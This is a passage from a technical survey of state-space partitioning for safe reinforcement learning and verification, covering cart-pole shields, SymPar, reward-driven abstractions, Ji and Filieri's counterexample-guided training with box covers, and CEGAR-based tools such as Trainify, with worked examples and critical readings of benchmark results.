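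The controller pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons and can change direction every 0.02 seconds. The pole must stay within 0.2095 radians, or 12 degrees, of upright. Its motion depends on its angle θ, its angular velocity ω and the force, but not on the cart's position or velocity. The shield therefore needs only θ and ω.

The procedure had six steps:

1. The researchers started from the 20 × 20 grid over θ and ω on which the full computation deletes every cell.
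2. They stopped the computation after three rounds. Spurious paths had less time to accumulate, so some cells survived. The resulting strategy guarantees safety for only three control steps, but its shape resembles that of the full shield.
3. For each angle, they found the highest and lowest angular velocities at which the permitted actions change, and took the average of the two.
4. They fitted a cubic polynomial to these averages by least squares and obtained q(θ) = −141.6953θ³ − 4.5508θ.
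5. They replaced ω with z = ω − q(θ), the distance from the fitted curve.
6. They placed a new 20 × 20 grid over θ and z and ran the computation to the end.

At θ = 0.2, close to the limit, the curve q(θ) is about −2, so a pole that leans this far is roughly midway between the two boundaries only if it is already swinging back at about 2 radians per second. Subtracting q(θ) makes the sloping boundaries roughly horizontal, so a coarse grid can represent them.

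An unsound guess in the second step cannot make the final shield unsafe. The soundness argument holds for any f with a correct inverse, and here f⁻¹(θ, z) = (θ, z + q(θ)). If the cubic fits badly, the final computation finds fewer safe cells or none. The same approach could therefore use coordinates proposed by any method, including a learned one.

The arithmetic in this procedure is automatic, but people made most of the decisions. They left out the cart's position and speed, chose the initial grid and the degree of the polynomial, stopped after three rounds, noticed that the two boundaries were symmetric, and decided to transform ω and leave θ unchanged. Brorholt and colleagues describe a general version as future work. The test was also easy, because a 30 × 30 grid in the original coordinates already gives a shield in half a second. The method has not been tested on problems where no grid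 of feasible size works in the original coordinates, which is where it would be most useful.

### Reading the cuts from the simulator's code

*Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) derives the cells from the simulator's code. Its method, SymPar, uses symbolic execution, a technique for analysing software. A symbolic executor runs a program on a symbol x that stands for any value, instead of on a number such as x = 3. When it reaches an "if", it follows both branches and records what must be true of x for each. Together, the conditions along one route through the program form a path condition.

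An example shows how these conditions become cells. A car d metres from a wall moves towards it at v m/s, where v is at least 2. In each one-second step, the car either coasts (b = 0) or brakes (b = 1), and braking reduces its speed by 2 m/s.

```
def step(d, v, b):
    travel = v - b
    if travel >= d:
        return CRASH
    else:
        return d - travel, v - 2*b
```

SymPar executes the program once for each action, with the action fixed and the state symbolic. Coasting gives the path conditions v ≥ d and v < d. Braking gives v − 1 ≥ d and v − 1 < d. Each pair divides the state space in two, but a learning agent needs one partition that works for both actions. SymPar therefore combines every condition from the first pair with every condition from the second:

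| Coasting | Braking | Resulting cell | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| v ≥ d | v − 1 ≥ d | v ≥ d + 1 | both actions crash within a second |
| v ≥ d | v − 1 < d | d ≤ v < d + 1 | only coasting crashes within a second |
| v < d | v − 1 ≥ d | none | impossible |
| v < d | v − 1 < d | v < d | neither action crashes within a second |

A solver for logical formulas finds and removes the impossible combination, which leaves three cells with diagonal boundaries. If the program contained a term such as v², the boundaries could be curved. The number of cells depends on the program's branches, not on the size of the space. In the researchers' main example, a mouse looks for cheese in a room with a trap. SymPar divides the room into 51 cells whether it measures 10 × 10 or 1,000 × 1,000.

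For random events, the executor gives each draw its own symbol and then replaces each path's condition with one that holds if some draw would lead down that path. Two paths may then be possible from the same state, so their conditions can overlap and SymPar has to intersect them. If a program has loops, the execution may never end, so the user has to limit its depth. SymPar puts all states not covered within this limit into one additional cell, so the result is still a complete partition.

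The method's two main drawbacks are that the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches, and that the number of combinations can be as large as the product of the numbers of path conditions for all actions.

### What a single step cannot reveal

The three cells in the car example separate states by what can happen in the next second, but a safe region depends on the whole future. A car 10 metres from the wall and moving at 9 m/s belongs to the cell v < d. If it brakes, after one second it is 2 metres from the wall and still moving at 7 m/s, so it crashes during the next second. A car moving at the same speed but 100 metres from the wall belongs to the same cell, yet it can stop in time because stopping from 9 m/s takes about 20 metres.

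The usual safe-cell computation would therefore fail on this partition. It deletes the cell v ≥ d + 1 in the first round, because both actions lead to a crash. Each of the other two cells contains states from which the car crashes or enters the deleted cell whatever it does, so the computation deletes both in the second round. Symbolically executing several steps would reveal the danger earlier, but each additional step can multiply the number of paths.

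The bouncing ball has the same problem. A simulator needs a branch at the hitting height of 4 metres, but it does not need one at 8.9 m/s, the minimum speed the ball must have after a bounce to reach that height again.

The cells also depend on how the program is written. If the simulator compared d with the stopping distance v²/4, SymPar would find the exact limit beyond which braking comes too late. If it used a smooth formula with no branches, SymPar would find only one cell. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge that this happens with the cart-pole, whose equations of motion contain no branches. The change of coordinates works for the cart-pole because it relies on the shape of the computed boundaries rather than on how the program expresses the dynamics.

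### What the benchmarks measured

The researchers tested SymPar on eight learning problems, four discrete and four continuous. They compared it with tile coding, implemented as an ordinary grid, and with CAT-RL, which splits cells during learning. For the continuous problems, they gave tile coding about as many cells as SymPar had found and gave CAT-RL the same total running time. Each episode ended in success, failure or a timeout. The table gives the shares of successes and failures during learning on the continuous problems.

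| Problem | SymPar | Tile coding | CAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse in a room | 51 cells: 13.2% success, 4.8% failure | 64 cells: 0%, 0% | 100 cells: 1.7%, 1.5% |
| Braking car | 81 cells: 89.1%, 10.9% | 81 cells: 82.0%, 18.0% | 127 cells: 34.0%, 66.0% |
| Mountain car | 70 cells: 82.2%, 0% | 81 cells: 59.4%, 0% | 16 cells: 78.7%, 0% |
| Random walk | 184 cells: 61.2%, 11.1% | 196 cells: 6.5%, 5.1% | 52 cells: 41.8%, 31.8% |

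SymPar had the most successes on all four problems, and also on the four discrete ones, but other methods sometimes failed less often. In the random walk, where the agent has to avoid a hole, tile coding failed less than half as often, but mainly because 88% of its episodes ran out of time. In a discrete problem with two agents, SymPar failed in 82.6% of episodes and CAT-RL in 74.7%.

The experiment counted safety failures, such as crashes and falls, while the agents were still exploring. No shield was computed and no finished policy was verified. With SymPar's cells, the braking car still crashed in about one training episode in nine. The benchmarks are therefore evidence about learning speed and do not show whether any cell is safe.

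Ghaffari and colleagues also tested whether states in the same cell behave alike. In each of three problems, they chose five cells and five states per cell, then compared the rewards a trained policy earned starting from those states. Within a cell, the rewards differed by at most a few tenths of a percent. This supports using the cells for learning, but 25 states per problem is a small sample, and states that earn the same reward may not be equally safe.

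SymPar would still be useful to someone who wanted a proof. Its solver produces an example state for every cell, and the researchers start learning episodes from these states so that the agent visits every cell at least once. A verifier could test the same states, including those in narrow cells that a regular grid of sample points might miss. It would still have to find the transitions between cells, and Ghaffari and colleagues note that extracting such a model from simulator code would require its own efficient methods.

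### Partitions learned for reward

Reinforcement-learning researchers divided continuous spaces long before they wanted to verify the results. Ghaffari and colleagues trace the practice to BOXES, a control system from 1968. In the 1990s, Andrew Moore's parti-game algorithm found its own partition, but needed a known goal region and a simple controller that could steer towards a neighbouring cell. Uther and Veloso's Continuous U-Tree (1998) divided the space with a decision tree.

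These partitions are meant to help an agent earn more reward from less experience. Loscalzo and Wright's *Automatic State Space Aggregation Using a Density Based Technique* describes one common principle, merging states that have the same best action. This can shrink the space far more than merging only states with equal values, but the best policy for the merged states may not be optimal for the original problem.

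Their own method uses an even less direct signal. A neural network reduces each state to a number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm counts how often the agent visits each part of this interval. It then places cuts midway between the most visited parts. In the mountain car task, where a weak car must build up momentum to leave a valley, the method needed 3.4 cells on average, whereas the fixed grid did best with 50. Visit counts are a poor guide to where to place cuts for safety, because a good agent rarely enters dangerous states.

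Conditional abstraction trees, the method behind CAT-RL, use Q-values to decide which cells to split. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. In *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Dadvar, Nayyar and Srivastava (2022) start with a few large cells and let the agent learn for a while. They then split the cells in which the Q-values of some action have a high standard deviation, and repeat the process.

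The paper's example is a 4 × 4 grid world with a pit at (2, 2) and a goal at (4, 4). The reward is −1 for each move, −10 for the pit and +10 for the goal. The first partition divides the grid into quarters. The Q-values vary widely in the quarters with the pit and the goal, so the algorithm splits those and can leave the other two whole. The resulting partition is "conditional" because the cuts along one axis depend on the position along the other. For instance, x has the ranges {1, 2}, {3} and {4} when y is above 2, but {1}, {2} and {3, 4} when y is 2 or less.

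*Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava, 2025) extends this to cells whose sides need not be parallel to the axes. Its method, PEARL, also divides the range of each action. A robot in the middle of an office may treat any movement between 0.25 and 0.5 units as one action, while near an obstacle it needs the narrower range from 0 to 0.1. Because the robot draws the distance at random from the chosen range, a safety proof would have to cover every distance in that range.

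PEARL combines two signals to determine where to split. Early in learning, value estimates are unreliable, so it mainly uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between the reward the agent expected and the updated estimate after the next step. Later it gives more weight to differences in estimated value.

Reward can hide a difference in safety, as a pair of states with the same scoring as in the grid world shows. In both, the best action is to move right, and future rewards count in full:

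- From state A, the agent always reaches the goal in five moves. Its expected reward is 10 − 5 = 5.
- From state B, one move leads to the goal with a probability of 80% and to the pit with a probability of 20%. Its expected reward is −1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.

If a cell contains only these two states, the Q-values of moving right have a standard deviation of zero, so a conditional abstraction tree has no reason to split it. A shield has to treat the states differently, because A belongs to the safe region and B does not. If they stay in one cell, a sound shield must label the whole cell unsafe, including A. Conversely, two safe states at different distances from the goal have different values, so the tree may put them in separate cells with no benefit to safety.

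PEARL's early signal could separate A from B. The agent expects 5 points in both states, and from A each step matches this expectation. From B, the move is either 4 points better than expected or 16 points worse, so the errors vary widely. But this variation measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and a harmless lottery with the same payoffs would produce the same errors.

A larger penalty for the pit would make B's value much lower and lead to a split. But with a penalty of 1,000 points, a state that leads to the pit with a probability of 0.4% again has almost the same value as A. With any finite penalty, some risk of failure lowers a state's value no more than a few extra moves would.

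## Boxes fitted to the failures an agent has met

A rule that splits cells by reward can leave a safe state and a risky one in the same cell. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, instead draw the boundaries around recorded failures. Their agent starts without a model of its environment and discovers dangers by encountering them. Their method builds a small finite model from the agent's records, picks out the parts that explain its failures, and lets the agent practise in those parts before it returns to the real environment.

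"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than for a shield. The user sets a threshold λ, and the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state must not exceed it. With λ = 0.2, the agent may fail in up to one episode in five. When the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives a signal from the environment and the episode ends.

### Covering the failures with few boxes

A box is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Given all the states visited so far, the search problem is to find the smallest number of boxes such that

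- every visited unsafe state lies in at least one box, and
- at most a fraction f of the visited safe states lie in any box.

Suppose a robot moves around a room with two pits in the floor. It has fallen in four times, at (2, 2), (3, 3), (7, 3) and (8, 2), and has recorded 20 safe positions. Two of these, (5, 2) and (5, 3), lie in the passage between the pits. The other 18 all have y above 4.

A single box around all four failures must span at least 2 to 8 in x and 2 to 3 in y, so it also contains both positions in the passage, which are 10% of the safe positions.

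| Tolerance f | Safe positions allowed in boxes | Fewest boxes | A solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 1 | [2, 8] × [2, 3] |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2 | [2, 3] × [2, 3] and [7, 8] × [2, 3] |

The two-box solution is better for the robot because it leaves the passage open. It also satisfies the looser limit, f = 0.10, but the objective is to use the fewest boxes, so the optimum under that limit is the single box that closes the passage.

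The limit also depends on where the agent spends its time. If the robot records another 20 safe positions in the far part of the room, 5% of the total becomes two positions. The single box is then also allowed at f = 0.05, although the robot has learned nothing new about the passage.

### Why the search is hard

Computer scientists call this kind of task red-blue set cover. The chosen sets must cover the blue elements, here the unsafe states, and should avoid the red ones. Carr, Doddi and colleagues (1999), in *On the red-blue set cover problem*, look for sets that cover all the blue elements and as few red ones as possible. Ji and Filieri instead minimise the number of sets and cap the number of red elements covered. Ashok, Kolay and Saurabh (2015), in *Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Geometric Red Blue Set Cover*, study the matching yes-or-no question of whether at most a given number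 of sets can cover all the blue elements and at most a given number of red ones.

These problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. They are also hard to approximate. In ordinary set cover, which has no red elements, a greedy algorithm covers n elements with at most 1 + ln n times the smallest possible number of sets. Carr and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm for the red-blue version can guarantee a result that close to the optimum unless P = NP. The best guarantee in *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover* (2023) is a factor of roughly the cube root of the number of sets.

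Those results allow arbitrary sets, and boxes have more structure. For example, one large box solves the problem if there are no safe states to avoid. But *The Class Cover Problem with Boxes* (Bereg, Cabello and colleagues, 2012) shows that the problem is already NP-hard in the plane when the boxes may contain no red points, which corresponds to f = 0. For the same case, *Approximability of (Simultaneous) Class Cover for Boxes* (Cardinal, Dallant and Iacono, 2021) gives a new proof that even coming within a certain constant factor of the optimum is NP-hard. Simpler shapes do not necessarily make the problem easier. *Red Blue Set Cover Problem on Axis-Parallel Hyperplanes and Other Objects* (Abidha and Ashok, 2022) proves that the version of Carr and colleagues remains NP-hard when every set consists of the points on one horizontal or vertical line.

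Hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular room with a few pits may still be easy. Shrinking a box until every side touches a failure keeps the same failures covered, so the solver needs to consider only a finite number of boxes. Fifty failures with different coordinates allow 1,275 intervals per dimension, which gives about 1.6 million candidate boxes in the plane and 2.6 trillion in four dimensions. The solver has to choose a combination of these boxes.

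Ji and Filieri use branch and bound, a standard method that arranges the combinations in a tree. Each branch adds another box, and the algorithm keeps the best complete solution found so far. It can abandon a branch that already uses as many boxes as that solution. It can also abandon a branch whose boxes contain too many safe states, because adding boxes never removes a safe state from the cover. In the example with f = 0.05, this rules out every combination that includes the large box.

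The user also sets a minimum length d for every side of a box. This keeps the boxes from shrinking to single points, but it can make them cover narrow safe passages. If two failures are less than d apart and each gets a box of width d centred on it, the boxes overlap and cover everything between them. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that a safe strip narrower than d between two unsafe regions may stay misclassified even after the agent has visited it.

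Boxes also fit slanted boundaries badly. Suppose the agent has failed at (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (10, 10), and has found that the grid points directly beside this diagonal are safe. Any box that contains two of the failures also contains safe points, so f = 0 requires ten boxes. One narrow diagonal strip would cover all ten failures. The general definition allows such shapes, but Ji and Filieri chose boxes because they take less computation.

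### From boxes to a finite model

At first, the model treats the whole space as safe. The agent explores with Q-learning, which stores Q-values in a table. In continuous spaces, it uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates them with a neural network. After each episode, a statistical test updates its estimate of the agent's probability of failure. In the experiments, the test interrupts exploration once it has at least 50 samples and the failure probability is more likely to be above λ than below it.

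When a new failure lies in a cell marked safe, the method updates the partition by placing a box of at least the minimum size around the failure and splitting the cell. Each update repairs the cover only locally, so the boxes may not be the smallest possible set.

Next, the method estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If the agent has moved right from a cell 40 times and landed in an unsafe cell 8 of those times, the estimate is 8/40 = 0.2. Unlike some other methods, this one doesn't add a confidence interval, so no failures in three attempts and no failures in 3,000 both give an estimate of zero.

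Repeated splitting can produce too many cells for the later steps, so the method merges neighbours that behave alike. Let P(C, a, unsafe) be the estimated probability that action a leads from cell C to any unsafe cell in one step, and define P(C, a, safe) in the same way. Two adjacent cells C and C′ are ε-similar if they have the same label and, for every action a,

|P(C, a, unsafe) − P(C′, a, unsafe)| ≤ ε and |P(C, a, safe) − P(C′, a, safe)| ≤ ε.

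The two probabilities for a cell add up to one, so the second inequality follows from the first. The rule therefore compares only the chance of failing in the next step. After a round of merging, the method compares the new, larger cells and continues until no pair qualifies.

The result can depend on the order in which cells are merged. Take three safe cells in a row, A, B and C, visited equally often, with a single action and failure probabilities of 0, 0.04 and 0.08. With ε = 0.05, A is similar to B and B to C, but A is not similar to C. If the method merges A and B first, their combined probability is 0.02, too far from C's 0.08 for another merge. If it merges B and C first, A stays separate. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general difficulty with approximate similarity. Merging requires groups in which every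 state counts as equivalent to every other, but tolerances add up along a chain. Definitions that force such groups have side effects, such as distinguishing two systems that behave exactly alike.

A comparison of single steps misses danger further ahead, as SymPar's cells do. The rule treats a car that can no longer stop in time the same as one far from the wall, as long as neither crashes in the next step. Ji and Filieri consider the coarseness far from danger an advantage because it saves cells for the area around known failures. That works well for a robot that can stop or turn at any moment, but less well for a system with momentum.

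Even requiring states to be similar over many steps would not remove the error. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) proves that if a notion of similarity compares states over enough future steps, the error in a checked property grows at most linearly with the number of steps. A difference of 0.01 per step could thus add up to 0.2 over 20 steps, as large as the threshold λ in most of the experiments.

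### Training inside a counterexample

The finite model now shows how the agent fails. A probabilistic counterexample is a part of the model that alone raises the probability of failure above λ. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013) developed the underlying method in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* to help engineers debug faulty models. They looked for the smallest set of components that causes the fault.

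In the room with the pits, suppose that λ is 0.2 and the model contains these transitions:

| Cell | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | detour | goal, 100% |
| Start | short cut | passage, 100% |
| Passage | fast | pit, 30%; goal, 70% |
| Passage | slow | pit, 10%; goal, 90% |

The smallest counterexample consists of two transitions, the short cut from the start to the passage and the high-speed move from the passage into the pit. Together they give a failure probability of 0.3. Moving slowly through the passage fails in only 10% of cases, which is within the limit λ, and the transitions to the goal do not contribute to failure.

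In a larger model, Ji and Filieri find the sub-model with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. The variable x(ℓ) is 1 if the sub-model includes transition ℓ and 0 if it does not. The variable π(s, a) is 1 if the policy picks action a in cell s. The variable p(s) stands for the probability of failure from s, and p(s, a, s′) for the part of it that passes through s′. The program minimises the total weight of the included transitions, subject to these main constraints:

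- p(s₀) > λ, where s₀ is the initial cell.
- p(s) = 1 in every unsafe cell.
- In every other cell, the policy picks at most one action, and p(s) = 0 if it picks none.
- p(s, a, s′) ≤ x(ℓ), so a transition outside the sub-model contributes nothing.
- p(s, a, s′) ≤ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′), so a transition contributes at most its own probability times the failure probability of the next cell.
- p(s) ≤ (1 − π(s, a)) + the sum of p(s, a, s′) over all s′, which limits p(s) to the contributions of the chosen action.

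Further constraints deal with loops. If two cells lead only to each other, neither can reach a pit, but the equations would still allow both a failure probability of 0.5, or any other value. Wimmer and colleagues rule this out by assigning such cells numbers that must increase along some path out of the loop. They also prove that deciding whether a critical set of a given weight exists is NP-complete, so this step, too, is hard in the worst case.

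The safety requirement applies to every possible policy, including one that heads for a pit. The model therefore violates it as soon as the records contain a sufficiently likely route to failure, even if the agent would never take that route. To focus on likely mistakes, Ji and Filieri give each transition a weight of one minus the normalised Q-value of its action, so including a transition whose action the agent values highly adds little weight.

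The objective also contains a small bonus for a higher failure probability, which breaks ties between sub-models of equal weight. Wimmer and colleagues keep the bonus too small to justify an extra transition. Ji and Filieri tie its size to the largest weight instead of the smallest, so the bonus from adding a low-weight transition can sometimes exceed that transition's weight. This is why they call their sub-models "(near-)minimal".

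The agent now trains offline in the sub-model. The method samples each simulated step from the estimated probabilities, then searches its records for a real transition between the same two cells. If it finds none, it discards the run. When a run reaches an unsafe cell, the agent receives a penalty, which lowers the Q-values of the actions that led there. In the example, every run goes through the passage into the pit, so the Q-values fall both for moving fast in the passage and for taking the short cut.

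This practice is deliberately pessimistic. Fast movement through the passage fails in 30% of real attempts but in every simulated run, because the sub-model leaves out the transition to the goal. Later exploration can correct the exaggerated values. To find other kinds of mistakes, the method excludes some transitions it has already used and solves the program again.

The penalty makes an action less likely but never blocks it, which is the main difference from a shield. The agent still tries random actions from time to time.

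### What the 40.3% measures

Ji and Filieri tested the method on four navigation problems, in what they call a preliminary evaluation. In DiscreteGrid, the agent must reach two goals in order, and each action has a 15% chance of sending it in a random direction. HybridGrid has the same layout but uses continuous positions and random step lengths. FrozenLake8x8 is a slippery 8 × 8 grid with holes, on which the agent moves as intended only a third of the time. MarsRover uses a map of part of a Martian canyon. Boxes cannot match the unsafe regions of this map exactly, so they set f to 0.15 for MarsRover and to 0.05 for the other three problems.

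They compared the method with ordinary Q-learning on the discrete problems and with DQN on the continuous ones. On the discrete problems, they also compared it with QL-LCRL, an earlier method that changes the reward to discourage unsafe behaviour. The table shows the average safety rate during exploration over ten runs, where the target is 1 − λ.

| Problem | Cells in the model | Target | Q-learning or DQN | QL-LCRL | Ji and Filieri | Relative gain over Q-learning or DQN |
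|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 30 | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.387 | 0.572 | 91.3% |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.401 | 0.443 | 30.7% |
| HybridGrid | 41 | 0.80 | 0.548 | – | 0.687 | 25.4% |
| MarsRover | 149 | 0.80 | 0.681 | – | 0.775 | 13.8% |

The four relative gains average 40.3%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The same calculation against QL-LCRL gives 47.8% and 10.5%, which average 29.1%. The abstract presents both averages as reductions in safety violations, while the introduction describes them as increases in the safety rate, but the table supports only the introduction's description. The share of failures was an average of 28.7% lower than with Q-learning and DQN, and 18.6% lower than with QL-LCRL.

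DiscreteGrid accounts for more than half of the first average, and without it the mean gain would be 23.3%. It suits the method unusually well because boxes fit its grid layout exactly and 30 cells can represent 3,200 states.

The gains are consistent across the four problems, but the improved averages still fall short of the targets. In DiscreteGrid, the agent still failed in about 43% of cases, although its safety rate rose above the target during training. Rewards matched or exceeded those of Q-learning and DQN on three problems, but fell from 0.947 to 0.86 on MarsRover.

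The safety rate also depended on the settings. On FrozenLake8x8, it was 45.8% with the largest penalty and 100 simulated episodes per sub-model. It dropped to 36.8%, not far above the 33.9% of ordinary Q-learning, when the test required much stronger evidence and ran less often. The method needed little computation. Solving one optimisation problem took 0.08 to 3.87 seconds on average on a laptop, and each round of offline training used 6 to 21 counterexamples.

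### What "conservative" covers

Ji and Filieri call their abstraction conservative because it preserves the safety invariant that every unsafe state the agent has visited lies in a cell marked unsafe. The boxes may cover too much of the space around these states.

This invariant covers only the records, whereas a sound abstraction also covers untested states. Suppose one of the pits fills the square from 2 to 4 in both dimensions, and the robot has fallen in at (2, 2) and (3, 3). The box [2, 3] × [2, 3] satisfies the invariant but covers only a quarter of the pit. The model marks the rest of the pit as safe, along with every other part of the room the robot has not visited.

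An agent that treated all unknown territory as forbidden could never leave its starting point, so it is understandable to presume that such territory is safe. But this presumption makes the model optimistic where information is missing. Before the first failure, the model contains no unsafe cells, and therefore no counterexample to learn from.

The boxes also do not mark the boundary of the safe region. An unsafe label means that the agent has already failed, so a hot-water tank at 96 litres with a newly opened valve would lie in a cell marked safe. The estimated transition probabilities can show that such a cell often leads to failure, but only after the agent has made the mistake. The agent learns the failures it has met, the boxes around them and the estimated risks, while a person supplies the signal that identifies failures, the threshold λ, the settings f, d and ε, and an environment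 where repeated failure is acceptable.

### What convergence adds and assumes

Two convergence results address the long run. The first concerns safe states that the boxes wrongly cover. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, their misclassification error eventually falls below any chosen bound u. The proof uses a standard theorem from learning theory, which gives the sufficient number of samples as the larger of

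(4/u) · log(2/δ) and (16vs/u) · log(3s) · log(13/u).

Here s is the number of boxes, and v measures how flexible a single box is, which is 4 in the plane. For ten boxes and u = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 500,000 samples if the logarithms are base 2. Ji and Filieri note that such bounds are usually far above the number of samples needed in practice.

The theorem requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, but an agent's successive states depend on one another and its policy changes as it learns. Ji and Filieri argue that because the agent always has some chance of choosing a random action, the probability of visiting any reachable state has a positive lower bound. For continuous spaces, they treat the minimum box size as an implicit grid. But this minimum can leave a narrow safe strip permanently misclassified, so the error can become arbitrarily small only if boxes of the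 permitted sizes can separate the safe states from the unsafe ones.

The argument relies on the agent eventually visiting every reachable unsafe state, so the model includes them all only after the agent has failed in each one. This may be acceptable in a simulator but not for a real car. The result also doesn't limit the number of failures along the way.

The second result is that the whole process eventually converges to a policy that earns the maximum reward and meets the safety requirement, provided that such a policy exists. Offline training therefore does not harm learning in the long run, but the result does not limit how long the agent may take to become safe. It also relies on the convergence of Q-learning, which requires a finite number of states and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. The DQN agents used for HybridGrid and MarsRover have no such convergence guarantee.

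If every policy with the maximum reward is too dangerous, the penalties and the rewards push the Q-values in opposite directions. Offline training may reduce failures during exploration, but Ji and Filieri concede that the agent can still settle on a policy that violates the requirement. The designer then has to relax the requirement or decide whether reward or safety takes priority.

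## Training on abstract states and refining them by counterexample

Ji and Filieri's agent has to fail before its partition improves. If a model of the dynamics is available, a model checker can search for failures in advance, and each spurious counterexample shows where the partition is too coarse. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) refines the partition there, then repeats the check. It began as a way to check hardware designs, and researchers have since adapted it to controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

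### The original loop

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced CEGAR in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). A chip has finitely many states, but usually too many to check one by one. A Fujitsu design tested in the paper had about 500 latches, each storing one bit, so the latches alone allow about 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Engineers had to group such states into an abstraction themselves. A longer version of the paper, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, calls this "typically a manual process, requiring considerable creativity and insight".

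CEGAR automates the grouping in four steps:

1. Build a coarse abstraction that over-approximates the system. Clarke and colleagues derive it from the control structures of the program under test.
2. Run a model checker on the abstraction. If the property holds there, it also holds for the original system, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the original system. If a real run can follow it, the system has a genuine fault, and the loop ends.
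4. If no real run can follow it, find the cell in which the real runs get stuck. Split this cell to separate the states that real runs reach from those that continue the path, then return to step 2.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, states from 3 upward are unsafe, and the spurious path goes from [0, 2) into [2, 4). When the algorithm replays this path, real runs from [0, 2) reach only the states between 2 and 2.2 in the second cell, so it splits that cell somewhere between 2.2 and 3. The next check succeeds if the cut is at 3, but a cut at 2.3 would produce another spurious counterexample and another round.

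The loop must end for a finite system, because every split adds a cell and there cannot be more cells than states. In a continuous space the number of cells has no such limit, so the loop may never end.

### Giving the network the cell instead of the state

A neural network that takes the exact state as input may output different actions at different points of one cell. To compute which states can follow from that cell, a verifier then has to bound the network's output over the whole cell. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by giving the network the cell as input instead of the exact state.

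In the mountain car task, the state consists of a position and a velocity. If the cells are 0.2 wide in position and 0.02 wide in velocity, the state (0.19, 0.01) lies in the cell [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02]. The network receives the four bounds 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02 instead of the exact state, so it selects the same action everywhere in the cell. The simulator applies this action to the exact state, and training otherwise proceeds as usual.

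Training on abstract states makes verification much simpler. The algorithm runs the network once per cell to get the action, then uses only the equations of motion, so the network's size and type don't affect the rest of the verification. But the controller cannot react to differences within a cell, so a coarse partition can lower its reward as well as weaken the proof.

In the 2021 work, the user chose how finely to divide the state space into cells. Jin and colleagues trained four controllers, then followed the transitions between cells breadth first from a small set of initial states, with a limit of 10 million cells.

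| Task | Property | Cells visited | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | the angle stays within 90° | 1,100 | 2 s | proved |
| Pendulum | a pole at or below angle 0 eventually swings back | 1,100 | 2 s | violation in the model |
| Mountain car | the car eventually reaches position 0.5 | 1.3 million | 19 min | proved |
| CartPole | the pole and the cart stay within limits | 10 million | 4 h 8 min | no violation before the limit |
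| Platoon of four cars | the cars never collide | 10 million | 5 h 59 min | no violation before the limit |

The mountain car's cells were 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 in velocity, so filling its state space would take about 25 billion of them. The search visited only 1.3 million because it followed a single policy from a starting interval ten cells wide. This guarantee covers only the states that the policy can reach from that interval, whereas a shield covers every cell it marks as safe.

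The searches for CartPole and the platoon ran breadth first, so they should establish safety for some number of initial steps, but they are not full proofs. Jin and colleagues do not report the number of steps. They attribute the violation of the second pendulum property to the over-approximation of the successors, so it may be spurious.

### The CartPole study

Jin and colleagues used CartPole to show how a person can find a suitable granularity. They began with cells of width 0.01 in all four dimensions, and the controller earned clearly less reward than an ordinary one. When they made the cells ten times narrower in the pole's angle, the reward nearly matched the ordinary controller's. They used this granularity as a baseline and, when the safety property failed at that granularity, tried three finer ones.

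The property required the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within π/15 (about 0.209) radians of upright. With a looser angle limit of 0.22 radians, the search stopped at a million cells.

| Cell widths (position, velocity, angle, angular velocity) | Cells visited | Limit of 0.209 | Limit of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | 450,000 | violation | violation |
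| 0.001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 | 510,000 | violation | proved in 13 min |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | 350,000 | violation | proved in 8 min |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 1,000,000 | undecided | undecided |

No granularity gave a complete proof of the original property. The researchers could prove it completely only by widening the safe range of the pole's angle by about 0.01 radians. They point out that the violations may come from the abstraction rather than from the controllers.

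Fewer cells were needed in the third row than in the second, despite the finer grid. Each row is for a newly trained network, and different policies visit different parts of the space. Splitting cells cannot shrink a shield's safe region if the transitions between cells are exact, but retraining may produce a worse policy.

### Refining and retraining in a loop

Jin, Tian and colleagues automated the refinement in *Trainify* (2022), which presents a tool of the same name. The loop works as follows:

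1. The user supplies the dynamics, the reward, the property and an initial cell width for each dimension.
2. The agent trains on the cells. Because the cells soon differ in size, the tool stores them in a search tree that quickly finds the cell containing the current state.
3. The tool builds a finite model of the trained controller. Starting from an initial cell, it encloses the successors in a box and draws an arrow to every cell that the box overlaps.
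4. A model checker tests the property on this model. If the property holds, the loop ends.
5. If not, the model checker returns the cells in which the property fails. The tool halves these cells, and training resumes on the new partition.

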